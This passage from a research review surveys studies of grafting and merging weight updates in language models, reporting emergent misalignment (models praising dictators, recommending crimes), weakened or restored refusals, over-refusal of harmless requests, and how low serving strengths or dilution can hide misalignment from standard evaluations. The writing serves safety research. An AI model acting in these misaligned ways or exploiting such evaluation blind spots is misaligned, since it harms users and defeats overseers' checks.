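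*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found spillover from moral concerns to answers on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Across 14 models and six outcomes, the answers moved in the predicted direction 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses such links by adding only a few directions to a model and relying on each to move neighboring values too.

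*Persona Cartography* offers the best evidence on spillover from changes to the weights. Each of its ten main adapters raises or lowers one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Every adapter moved its target trait more than any other, but none moved that trait alone. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion in Llama 3.1 8B, both traits ended up close to where the separate adapters had put them. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

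The adapters also changed what the model refused. Lowering agreeableness made it comply with more harmful requests, which may be because the training description of agreeableness includes altruism as well as compliance. Raising agreeableness made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding an adapter that raises conscientiousness kept most of the resistance and removed most of the unnecessary refusals. A second graft can therefore sometimes correct a side effect of the first, provided that someone has measured that side effect.

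Part of the spillover came from the training procedure, as in Kaplan's experiments with correct medical advice. The researchers trained a control adapter with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. The control adapter still changed how often the model apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the adapter that raises agreeableness did.

Values can also affect unrelated judgments. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences about 17 actions ranging from very moral to very immoral. They made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background. They asked models to rate the sentences for morality and grammar, and the objects for price. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The table shows how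 closely the models' ratings followed morality, and how closely their price ratings followed real prices.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The influence ran only one way, since grammar and price did not affect the models' moral ratings, which closely matched people's.

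To test whether moral information was causing the errors, the researchers reversed the moral direction in the activations while the models rated the sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55 and also improved grammar ratings. The model's moral judgments got worse, and their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as animal size, did not change.

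Cho, Li and Leshinskaya did not graft anything, but their result suggests that a graft that weakened a model's moral judgment could raise its score on a test of prices or grammar. A team that measured only capabilities would count that as an improvement. The overlap appeared in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so grafting into the base model instead would not avoid it. The researchers suspect that the overlap contributes to emergent misalignment, but have not yet tested this.

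## Harmful dispositions and refusals after grafting and merging

Training a model on narrowly harmful examples can cause broad bad behavior, called emergent misalignment. A graft made from such examples may carry this misalignment into the host model along with the narrow behavior the examples teach. Grafts and merges can also weaken or restore a model's refusal of harmful requests, which developers want to keep.

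### How researchers score emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the experiment that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of this behavior disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code itself.

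In the usual test, a model answers each of eight harmless questions 100 times. The questions include what it would do if it ruled the world and how to deal with boredom. Another language model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. In the original experiment, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48.

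### A graft that looks harmless at strength 1

Nutter and colleagues made grafts for Qwen3-14B from conversations containing either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and compared them with direct training on the same conversations. They ran each kind of training three times, which gave about 2,400 answers for each result in the table.

| Model | Misaligned answers, medical data | Misaligned answers, financial data |
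|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Graft at strength 1 | 0.13% | 0.0% |
| Graft at a higher strength | 15.8% (strength 3) | 12.2% (strength 2.5) |

At strength 1, the medical graft gave about three misaligned answers in 2,400. At strength 3, it was as misaligned as the directly trained model. The grafts' coherence was still around 90% at the strengths where misalignment peaked. But raising the directly trained model's strength to just 1.25 on the medical data pushed its coherence below 80%.

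Too little training doesn't explain the weak effect at strength 1. On the financial data, the graft's update was slightly larger than the one from direct training. Training the graft for three times as long made its update larger, but the grafted model still gave no misaligned answers at strength 1. Nutter and colleagues think the update needs extra strength because they fitted it to the base weights and then added it to different ones. They saw the weak effect only with chat data, though, so this mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

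A harmless result at one serving strength therefore doesn't show that an update is harmless. This matters because people do change the strength. For example, Nutter and colleagues served some grafts at 1.5 in an experiment where the intended behavior had come out weaker. Anyone testing an update from an unknown source should check for misaligned answers while raising the strength until the model becomes incoherent.

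The eight questions also leave out medicine and finance, so a score of zero at strength 1 doesn't rule out that the grafted model gave bad medical advice when asked for it.

### What merging does to emergent misalignment

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured the narrow and the broad behavior separately. They took four adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, two for Qwen2.5-14B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. They then mixed each one with a partner:

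merged update = (1 − λ) × harmful update + λ × partner's update

Here λ is the partner's share. In most experiments, they rescaled the partner's update to the same size as the harmful one, so that a given λ meant the same amount of dilution for every partner.

How much broad misalignment remained after merging depended almost entirely on which adapter the misaligned one was merged with. The table shows the remaining misalignment as a percentage of a baseline. If both adapters were misaligned, the baseline is the weighted average of their separate rates, and if the other adapter was harmless, it is the misaligned adapter's original rate.

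| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 0% |

The medical and financial adapters had learned different things, but both were broadly misaligned. An equal mixture of the two kept nearly all of this misalignment, while an equal mixture of a misaligned adapter and a harmless one kept almost none.

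Dilution removed more of the broad misalignment than of the bad advice the adapter had learned. When a harmless partner made up 40% of the mixture, Qwen's medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. Across the four adapters and seven mixtures, the bad advice survived significantly better in 22 of 28 cases, and the broad misalignment did not survive significantly better in any. Moving the cutoffs for alignment and coherence never reversed the order.

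A team that merges a suspect adapter into a harmless mixture and then asks the eight general questions may therefore find nothing wrong with a model that still gives dangerous medical advice. The graft at strength 1 may have the same problem. When Zhou and Rodolà shrank a harmful adapter without adding a partner, the broad misalignment again faded first. Nutter and colleagues would need to ask their graft medical questions to check whether it gives dangerous advice.

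Some merging methods suppress misalignment more than others. DARE drops entries of an update at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES keeps only the largest entries. If two updates would push a weight in opposite directions, it chooses one direction. The table gives results with the partner's share at 20%.

| Method | Qwen, broad misalignment kept | Qwen, bad advice kept | Llama, broad misalignment kept | Llama, bad advice kept |
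|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| Keeping the largest entries | 40% | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| DARE and TIES combined | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |

TIES removed the most misalignment, but it also removed the most of what the adapter had been trained to do. It would probably have weakened a useful skill in the same adapter too, so it doesn't selectively remove harmful behavior. Pruning small weights doesn't either. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries in Qwen's harmful update preserved 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none.

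Rescaling the partner adapter also affects the result. Without rescaling, a 10% share of one strongly aligned adapter, trained for a retrieval task, removed both the broad misalignment and the bad advice, but a mathematics adapter gave the usual pattern. Developers who merge adapters without rescaling them could see either result.

Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging could create a broad trait that neither parent has, but only with a useful skill, extracting a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. An adapter trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on the tasks separately never exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. This is mildly reassuring about merging harmless adapters, but it comes from a single skill, not a test of misalignment.

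### Adding several harmful adapters together

Nadaf compared merging with joint training in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He trained four adapters, each on bad data from a different domain, and added them together without further training. He also trained a single adapter on all the data at once. He measured how much each change raised the log-probability, in nats, of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A gain of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely.

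Joint training raised the misaligned answers by 128.2 nats, and the merge raised them by 115.6. Three of the four adapters had a larger effect alone than the merge of all four, so merging lost most of their combined effect. This fits the result for pairs of misaligned adapters, where the mixture was about as misaligned as the adapters it combined, but no worse.

The gap between merging and joint training is weak evidence that joint training is more dangerous. An adapter trained on harmless data from four domains raised the log-probability of the same misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, so most of the measured effect comes from fine-tuning on varied data of any kind. When Nadaf adjusted for the increased likelihood of aligned answers, the increase for misaligned answers was 9.2 nats larger with merging than with joint training. Ratings of the models' actual answers distinguish harmful from harmless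 training data much more clearly. The model trained jointly on harmful data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the one trained on harmless data.

Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment by editing the weights. Before any harmful training, he had the model read identical text attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated domains. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Removing random directions left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%.

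Subtracting the corresponding part of a finished weight update did not reduce misalignment. That part was only 0.3% of the update, and removing it deleted no more than removing a random part of equal size. Two other edits to the finished weights also failed. All three edits used the same method to translate activations into weights, so a better method might succeed. For now, it seems easier to prevent a donor model from becoming harmful than to fix it before grafting.

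### How merging with a base model weakens safety

Some developers merge a post-trained model back towards its base model to correct overconfidence. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested mixtures across the full range between the two models. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. ToxiGen tests whether a model produces toxic text, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, and a lower score is safer. IFEval again measures instruction-following, and MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge.

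| Post-trained share | ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 41.4 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 44.1 |
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 |

Merging in a 10% share of the base model hardly affected instruction-following but removed about two-thirds of the improvement in toxicity from post-training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same share removed all of that improvement. The toxicity score, where higher is better, fell from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3. A team that tested only skills would have missed this loss, because knowledge improved slightly and overconfidence fell.

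Hu and colleagues conclude that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which is already public, but their figures don't quite support this. Every Qwen mixture scored slightly worse than the base on toxicity, and most scored slightly worse on hazardous knowledge, though the gaps are at most 2.5 points and may be noise. A more serious problem is that the 90% Gemma mixture follows instructions about four times as well as the base model, so comparable safety scores don't make the two equally risky.

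Neither test measures refusals directly, but in the chat-vector experiments, using only half of the post-training change weakened those too.

### Restoring refusals by adding an update

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, as Kaplan's correct medical advice did. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a repair called RESTA, which is a graft of a safety update:

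repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ × (aligned weights − unaligned weights)

The aligned weights are those of the original chat model. The unaligned weights come from a copy that the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests. The difference between their weights should mostly reflect safety, because both models can hold a conversation. Subtracting the base model's weights instead would also have captured what makes the chat model a helpful assistant. The serving strength γ was 0.5.

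The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five datasets, covering three languages, coding and mathematics. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of their 550 test questions. Fine-tuning with adapters raised this rate to an average of 33.6%, and the safety update lowered it to 13.2%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the update lowered the average from 22.2% to 4.7%. The update reduced scores on the five tasks by an average of 0.8 points with adapters and less with full fine-tuning.

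Bhardwaj and colleagues drew 100 of the examples for their unaligned copy from the same 550 questions, which inflates these results. But in the adapter experiments, harmful answers also fell from 18.2% to 5.9% on a separate set of questions. The researchers did not check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

The same repair can do much more damage in other models. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried it on models fine-tuned to sort questions by topic. They also tested their own version, which adds only part of the safety update. To choose that part, they run 128 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, through the aligned model. They then find the main directions in each layer's output and discard the part of the update outside them. If a layer's safety update were (3, 1) and only the first direction mattered, the method would add (3, 0). The method keeps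 more directions in layers where safety information is spread more widely.

| Model and repair | Accuracy at sorting questions | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no repair | 63% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole safety update | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, main directions only | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no repair | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole safety update | 63% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main directions only | 68% | 100% |

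In Llama, adding the whole update lowered accuracy by 38 points and restored only a third of the refusals. Zhou and colleagues explain that a safety update also contains changes that suppress general ability. Their version avoids this loss on the sorting task. However, a model that refuses anything resembling a harmful request would also reach a 100% refusal rate, so such a rate needs to be checked against harmless requests.

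Over-refusal can transfer along with refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. They compared attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. They tested the resulting models on harmful requests that the donor refused and the host did not.

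In a reasoning model from DeepSeek, copying every feed-forward matrix restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful requests, while copying the attention matrices restored 5, 2 and 10. But the model with the copied feed-forward matrices also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests that the donor wrongly refuses, and the model with the copied attention matrices refused none of them. In a Llama pair, the feed-forward matrices again accounted for most of the restored refusals and caused no over-refusal, although that test had only five harmless requests.

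Zong and colleagues infer that refusals are concentrated in the feed-forward matrices. Size may explain part of this, since these matrices hold about four times as many parameters as the attention matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that copying more of the aligned feed-forward matrices sometimes reduced refusals, so a partial safety graft can work better than a complete one.

### Combining refusals with other skills

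Merging a safety-trained model with a specialist model can damage what either one learned. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse harmful requests and another to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale. They then merged the two copies with equal weights, using four methods.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
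|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged with DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The fourth method, an average along a curve, gave almost the same results as plain averaging. All the merged models still refused, but their grading collapsed. The two updates were almost exactly perpendicular, so they did not push the weights in opposite directions. But the refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer, partly because it came from 29 times as many examples. This is another case where perpendicular updates did not act independently.

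Training set size doesn't fully explain the result. When the team retrained the refusal model on as many examples as the grading model, three of the four merges still graded no more than 10.5% correctly. The fourth, which combined DARE and TIES, reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%.

Choudhary and colleagues interpret the collapse as a loss of the ability to recognize harm, but the model may still recognize harm without reporting it as a grade. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time if the grades were equally common, so a model that scores 0.6% is probably refusing or answering in the wrong format.

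*LED-Merging* tries to prevent such conflicts by choosing which weights each model contributes. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' (2025) *LED-Merging*, the procedure has three steps:

1. Locate the important weights for each task, in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. A weight's importance is the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient on examples of the task.
2. Keep only the weights that rank highly in both models.
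3. Drop any weight that more than one task has selected, then add the remaining parts of the updates to the base model.

The table shows merges of a general assistant, a mathematics model and a coding model, all versions of Llama 3 8B. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a lower score means a safer model.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Grade-school mathematics | Basic coding |
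|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| Mathematics model | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% | not given |
| Coding model | 61.3% | 90.4% | not given | 33.6% |
| Sum of updates | 32.0% | 38.4% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| TIES | 41.3% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| Model Stock | 23.3% | 17.8% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 10.4% | 52.4% | 44.6% |

LED-Merging kept the merged model at least as safe as the assistant, while the plain sum and TIES made it considerably less safe. Model Stock, an older averaging method, did almost as well as LED-Merging on HarmBench and slightly better on both skills. Ma and colleagues say LED-Merging preserves 95% of the specialists' performance, but on mathematics it kept only about two-thirds.

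The trade-off was sharper in Mistral 7B. The merged model complied with 16.0% of HarmBench requests, far fewer than the assistant (54.8%) or the mathematics model (46.0%). But it solved only 50.3% of the grade-school problems, barely more than the assistant (50.2%) and far fewer than the mathematics model (75.4%). On harder competition problems, it scored 14.2%, between the assistant (9.7%) and the mathematics model (27.3%).

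## Copying layers and moving updates between models with different weights

Zong and colleagues found that copying feed-forward matrices can restore a model's refusals. Researchers who copy whole layers to improve mathematics overwrite the same kind of matrices, so they could add or remove refusals without noticing. Copying works best between models that share a base model. Moving an update into a model that was trained separately also requires a way to translate the update to that model's weights.

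### Choosing which layers to copy

Lee and colleagues worked with six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set contains a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning-trained model. To find the layers that reasoning training had reorganized, they adapted a method that neuroscientists use to arrange brain regions by how similar their connections to other regions are.

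1. Run 87 mathematics problems through the base model and the reasoning-trained model, and record the activations at 11 points in every layer.
2. Within each model, compare every point with every other point. The measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is high when two points treat the same pieces of text as similar.
3. Reduce each point's similarities to a single coordinate, so that points with similar profiles get similar coordinates, and average the coordinates within each layer.
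4. Line up the two models' coordinates and calculate how far each layer has shifted.
5. Smooth the shifts over three neighboring layers, and select the longest unbroken run in which the shift is at least 70% of its maximum.

If the smoothed shifts in six layers were 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the rule would select the third, fourth and fifth layers. The team copied every weight in the selected layers from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned host. They raised the threshold to 85% for Llama, where the 70% rule had selected 15 of the 32 layers.

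The size of the weight changes was a poor guide to which layers to copy. It was almost uncorrelated with the shifts, and grafts of the layers that had changed most scored lower in all 18 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average. Panigrahi and colleagues had found much the same for individual weights.

### What the host gained and kept

Accuracy rose modestly without any additional training. The average gain was 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems used to choose the layers, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has 30 problems from an American high-school competition. On 413 further problems from the same collection as the 87, five of the six hosts gained between 0.7 and 3.6 points, and the largest Ministral model lost 1.0 point.

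Part of the gain may come from the grafted models' longer solutions. To test this, the researchers made five unmodified hosts write more by adding the word "Wait" whenever a host stopped early. On the 87 problems, this worked better than the graft in two hosts. On both AIME sets, the graft did better in four of the five, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

The grafted hosts still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% when the team copied equally many layers from elsewhere in the donor. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0% with the other layers. Some of the 8.1% loss is probably due to chance, since the models sample their answers and even an unmodified host would miss some problems on a second attempt.

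Factual recall did not transfer. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, five of the six donors scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher than their hosts. Grafting changed the hosts' scores by −5.0 to +2.8 points, and in those five pairs the host stayed closer to its original score than to its donor's. The scoring accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so some of the donors' advantage may come from longer replies. Still, a graft can transfer one of a donor's strengths without another, so an improvement in mathematics doesn't show that the donor's values also transferred.

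A test with UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that a trait may not be located only in the layers that transfer it. Copying six of UltraMedical's layers into the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama raised that model's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Replacing the same six layers in UltraMedical with the ordinary ones did not lower its score, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%, so UltraMedical did not depend on them for the skill. If a harmful disposition worked the same way, replacing the suspect layers could leave a model just as harmful as before, even though copying those layers into another model would spread the disposition.

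Lee and colleagues also copied reasoning layers into UltraMedical. At one position, 134 medical answers changed from wrong to right and 134 from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed the same even though more than a fifth of the answers changed. A refusal rate could likewise stay the same while the model changed which requests it refused. They tested mathematics, medicine, factual recall and the prediction of ordinary text, but not values or safety behavior.

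### What donor-likeness can show

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the hosts had come to behave like their donors. For one score, they ran the donor's written solutions through the host and the graft, and measured how far each model's next-token probabilities were from the donor's:

donor-trace score = 1 − (graft's distance from donor / host's distance from donor)

If the host's distance is 0.40 and the graft's is 0.28, the score is 0.30. A score of 1 means the graft's predictions match the donor's exactly, and a negative score means they are further from the donor's than the host's are. The generated-solution score measures how much more probable the graft's own solutions are under the donor than under the host, on a scale where the host is 0 and the donor is 1. The table shows both scores on AIME 2024.

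| Host | Change in accuracy (points) | Donor-trace score | Generated-solution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | +9.2 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | +5.6 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | +7.5 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 8B | −1.9 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 14B | +5.3 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Ministral 14B | −0.6 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

How much a host improved had little relation to how closely it came to resemble its donor. Ministral 8B gained 7.5 points while its predictions became less like its donor's, and Llama 8B became more like its donor but did slightly worse. Three of the hosts also improved on problems that neither they nor their donors usually solved, so the donor's layers evidently did something new in combination with the host's.

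These scores can't show whether values transferred, because they come only from solutions to math problems. Qwen 7B's score of 0.71 could reflect the donor's habit of checking its work, and it doesn't measure how the model would answer a request for help with a crime. A low score doesn't rule out a change in values either, because a graft could remove a model's refusals, which affect only a small share of prompts, and still leave most of its mathematical writing unchanged.

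Another of the team's tests would be easier to adapt for studying values. They chose problems where the donor's usual answer was wrong and differed from the host's, then counted how often the grafted model gave that wrong answer. In Qwen 7B, the rate rose from 2.1% to 8.3% on AIME 2024 and from 1.9% to 6.4% on AIME 2025. In the other hosts, it never rose by more than three percentage points. Researchers could do the same with moral dilemmas on which the donor and the host firmly disagree, and check whether the grafted model makes the donor's choices as firmly as the donor does.

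### Choosing single matrices by their activity

Yoon and colleagues choose which matrices to copy by the size of their outputs, without considering how the matrices relate to the rest of the model. They run the same problems through both models and record the average size of each matrix's outputs at the latest token. They then rank the matrices by how much this average differs between the models and copy between 8 and 128 of them into whichever model scores lower.

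The reported gains were measured on only 50 mathematics problems. When replies were cut off after 32 tokens, matrices from the newer Phi-3.5-mini doubled the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, but only from three correct answers to six. With a 512-token limit, its accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, the same as the donor's. The base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B went from 6% to 14% with matrices from its instruction-tuned version, which scored 30%.

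For each result, the team tried five different numbers of matrices on the same 50 problems and reported the best. They didn't compare their choice with an equal number of matrices picked at random. So their evidence that the rule finds the right components is much weaker than Lee and colleagues' evidence, which includes equally large grafts at other positions.

They did not test values or refusals either. In the Gemma pair, the eight matrices whose activity differed most were all attention matrices, whereas Zong and colleagues found that refusals depended mainly on feed-forward matrices. A small transplant of the matrices that differ most might therefore leave refusals mostly unchanged, but the two findings come from different models.

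### Why an update does not fit a separately trained model

Copying a donor's layers can make the host worse even when the two models share a base. Lee and colleagues copied layers into the base version of OLMo 3 7B from several stages of its reasoning training. The unmodified base model solved about 35 of the 87 problems. With layers 24 to 30 from 8,000 steps into training, it solved 42, but with the same layers from the end of training, only 12. The layers from the end of training had presumably come to depend on changes elsewhere in the donor that the host lacked.

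Copying layers or moving updates between models from separate training runs is harder still, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. In an invented example, network A has two inputs, p and q, and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 passes on p, neuron 2 passes on q, and the output is 2 times neuron 1 plus 3 times neuron 2. Network B is the same network with its neurons swapped, along with their connections, so it gives the same output.

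| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Output if p = 1 and q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p, weight 2 | q, weight 3 | 2p + 3q | 8 |
| B | q, weight 3 | p, weight 2 | 2p + 3q | 8 |
| A after training | p, weight 3 | q, weight 3 | 3p + 3q | 9 |
| B with A's update | q, weight 4 | p, weight 2 | 2p + 4q | 10 |
| B with the update reordered | q, weight 3 | p, weight 3 | 3p + 3q | 9 |

A and B give the same output for every input. Training then adds 1 to the weight on A's first neuron, which strengthens p. Adding the same update to B strengthens q instead, because B's first neuron computes q. Suppose p measures signs of harm in a request, q measures signs that the request is about medicine, and the output is the model's tendency to refuse. The update would make A more likely to refuse harmful requests and B more likely to refuse medical questions.

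Reordering the update solves the problem here because B is an exact rearrangement of A. Real models from separate training runs have also learned somewhat different things, and one may store information in a few neurons that another spreads across many.

### Aligning a larger model with a smaller one

Models of different sizes don't have matching numbers of neurons. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to move knowledge from the chat version of Llama 2 13B to that of Llama 2 7B. The 13B model has 40 layers, and each of its neurons has 5,120 connections to the main stream of activations. The 7B model has 32 layers and 4,096 such connections per neuron.

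Simple ways of making the sizes match ruined the smaller model's performance. The team tried 18 combinations of rules for dropping layers, dropping neurons and shortening the lists of weights. The smaller model originally scored 44.2% on MMLU, and no combination left it above 23%, about what guessing among four options would give. Part of the reason is that ordinary fine-tuning had changed individual weights by less than 0.002, while the additions made by an older transfer method often exceeded 0.005, and a few exceeded 1.

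Their own method, LaTen, learns a translation before adding anything permanently:

1. Run an example of the task through the larger model and score each neuron by how much it affects the probability of the answer.
2. Keep the 32 highest-scoring layers, and within them as many of the highest-scoring neurons as the smaller model has.
3. Pass the weights of these neurons through a small translating network that shortens each list from 5,120 numbers to 4,096.
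4. Add the result to the smaller model, measure its error on other examples, and adjust the translating network to reduce that error.

The last step uses fewer than 100 examples. The smaller model's weights stay fixed while the translating network learns. The table compares LaTen with the older method, which skips the translation.

| Test | Host (7B) | Donor (13B) | Older method, no alignment | LaTen |
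|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.2% | 52.9% | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 16.1% | 20.6% | 7.3% | 20.5% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 14.1% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 14.6% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 17.8% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% |

Alignment prevented the damage, but only the mathematics score improved by more than a point. That gain may be inflated, because Tan and colleagues had to run several experiments to find the best stopping point.

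Better donors did not help, so it is doubtful that much of the donor's knowledge reached the host. WizardCoder, a 13-billion-weight coding model, scores 56.7% on HumanEval, but the host scored 14.0% after a LaTen graft from it. Tan and colleagues also trained an adapter that started from the donor's weights, using 1,000 examples. It did worse on all four tests than an adapter that started from the host's own weights.

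These experiments tested knowledge, mathematics and coding, not values. If none of a donor's coding skill transfers to the host, its values may not transfer either. However, a failed transfer can still badly damage the host, as the unaligned grafts did. With any of these methods, accidental damage to the host's preferences seems more likely than a faithful copy of the donor's.

### Keeping only the changes that suit the host

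A simpler approach is to leave the donor's update in its original order and discard the parts that would increase the host's error. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2025) describes a version called GradFix. It runs a few labeled examples of the task through the host and calculates, for each example, whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the host's error. GradFix keeps an entry of the donor's update only if it moves the weight in the direction that would reduce the error for most of the examples.

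| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's update | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Vote of example 1 | raise | raise | raise |
| Vote of example 2 | raise | raise | lower |
| Vote of example 3 | lower | raise | raise |
| Majority | raise | raise | raise |
| Update added to the host | +0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |

When the votes are right, every remaining entry reduces the host's error or leaves it unchanged, provided that the update is small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. More examples make the votes more reliable. If p is the chance that one example gives the right sign for a weight, and the N examples are independent, the majority is right with a probability of at least

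1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

With 100 examples that are each right 60% of the time, this is 86%.

Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates from T5 v1.1, a Google language model, to FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of it. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified host | 43.5% |
| Donor's update added unchanged | 42.1% |
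| Fine-tuning on the examples used for voting | 42.3% |
| GradFix | 58.5% |
| Donor's update filtered with the signs from full fine-tuning | 65.9% |
| Full fine-tuning of the host | 89.4% |

GradFix worked far better than adding the update unchanged, but it recovered only about a third of the benefit of full fine-tuning. More accurate votes would close only part of the gap, since a large gap remained even with the correct signs.

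Experiments with CLIP image models show that the hard part of transferring an update is knowing whether each weight should go up or down, while the sizes of the donor's changes work well enough. A host model reached 92.9% accuracy with an update that combined the donor's sizes with the signs that full fine-tuning of the host would have produced. Full fine-tuning reached 94.7%, and the unmodified host scored 54.5%. GradFix gets the signs from labeled examples run through the host, so a graft of a value would depend heavily on the examples someone chose to represent it.

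The mathematical guarantee covers only the host's error on those examples. An entry that improves performance on the task but weakens refusals would pass the vote. Rinaldi and colleagues measured accuracy at classifying images and text, so their results can't show whether this happens. When they merge several tasks, they pool the votes across tasks. Developers could add examples of appropriate refusals to the vote in the same way, although the other examples could still outvote them.

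### Translating both sides of an update

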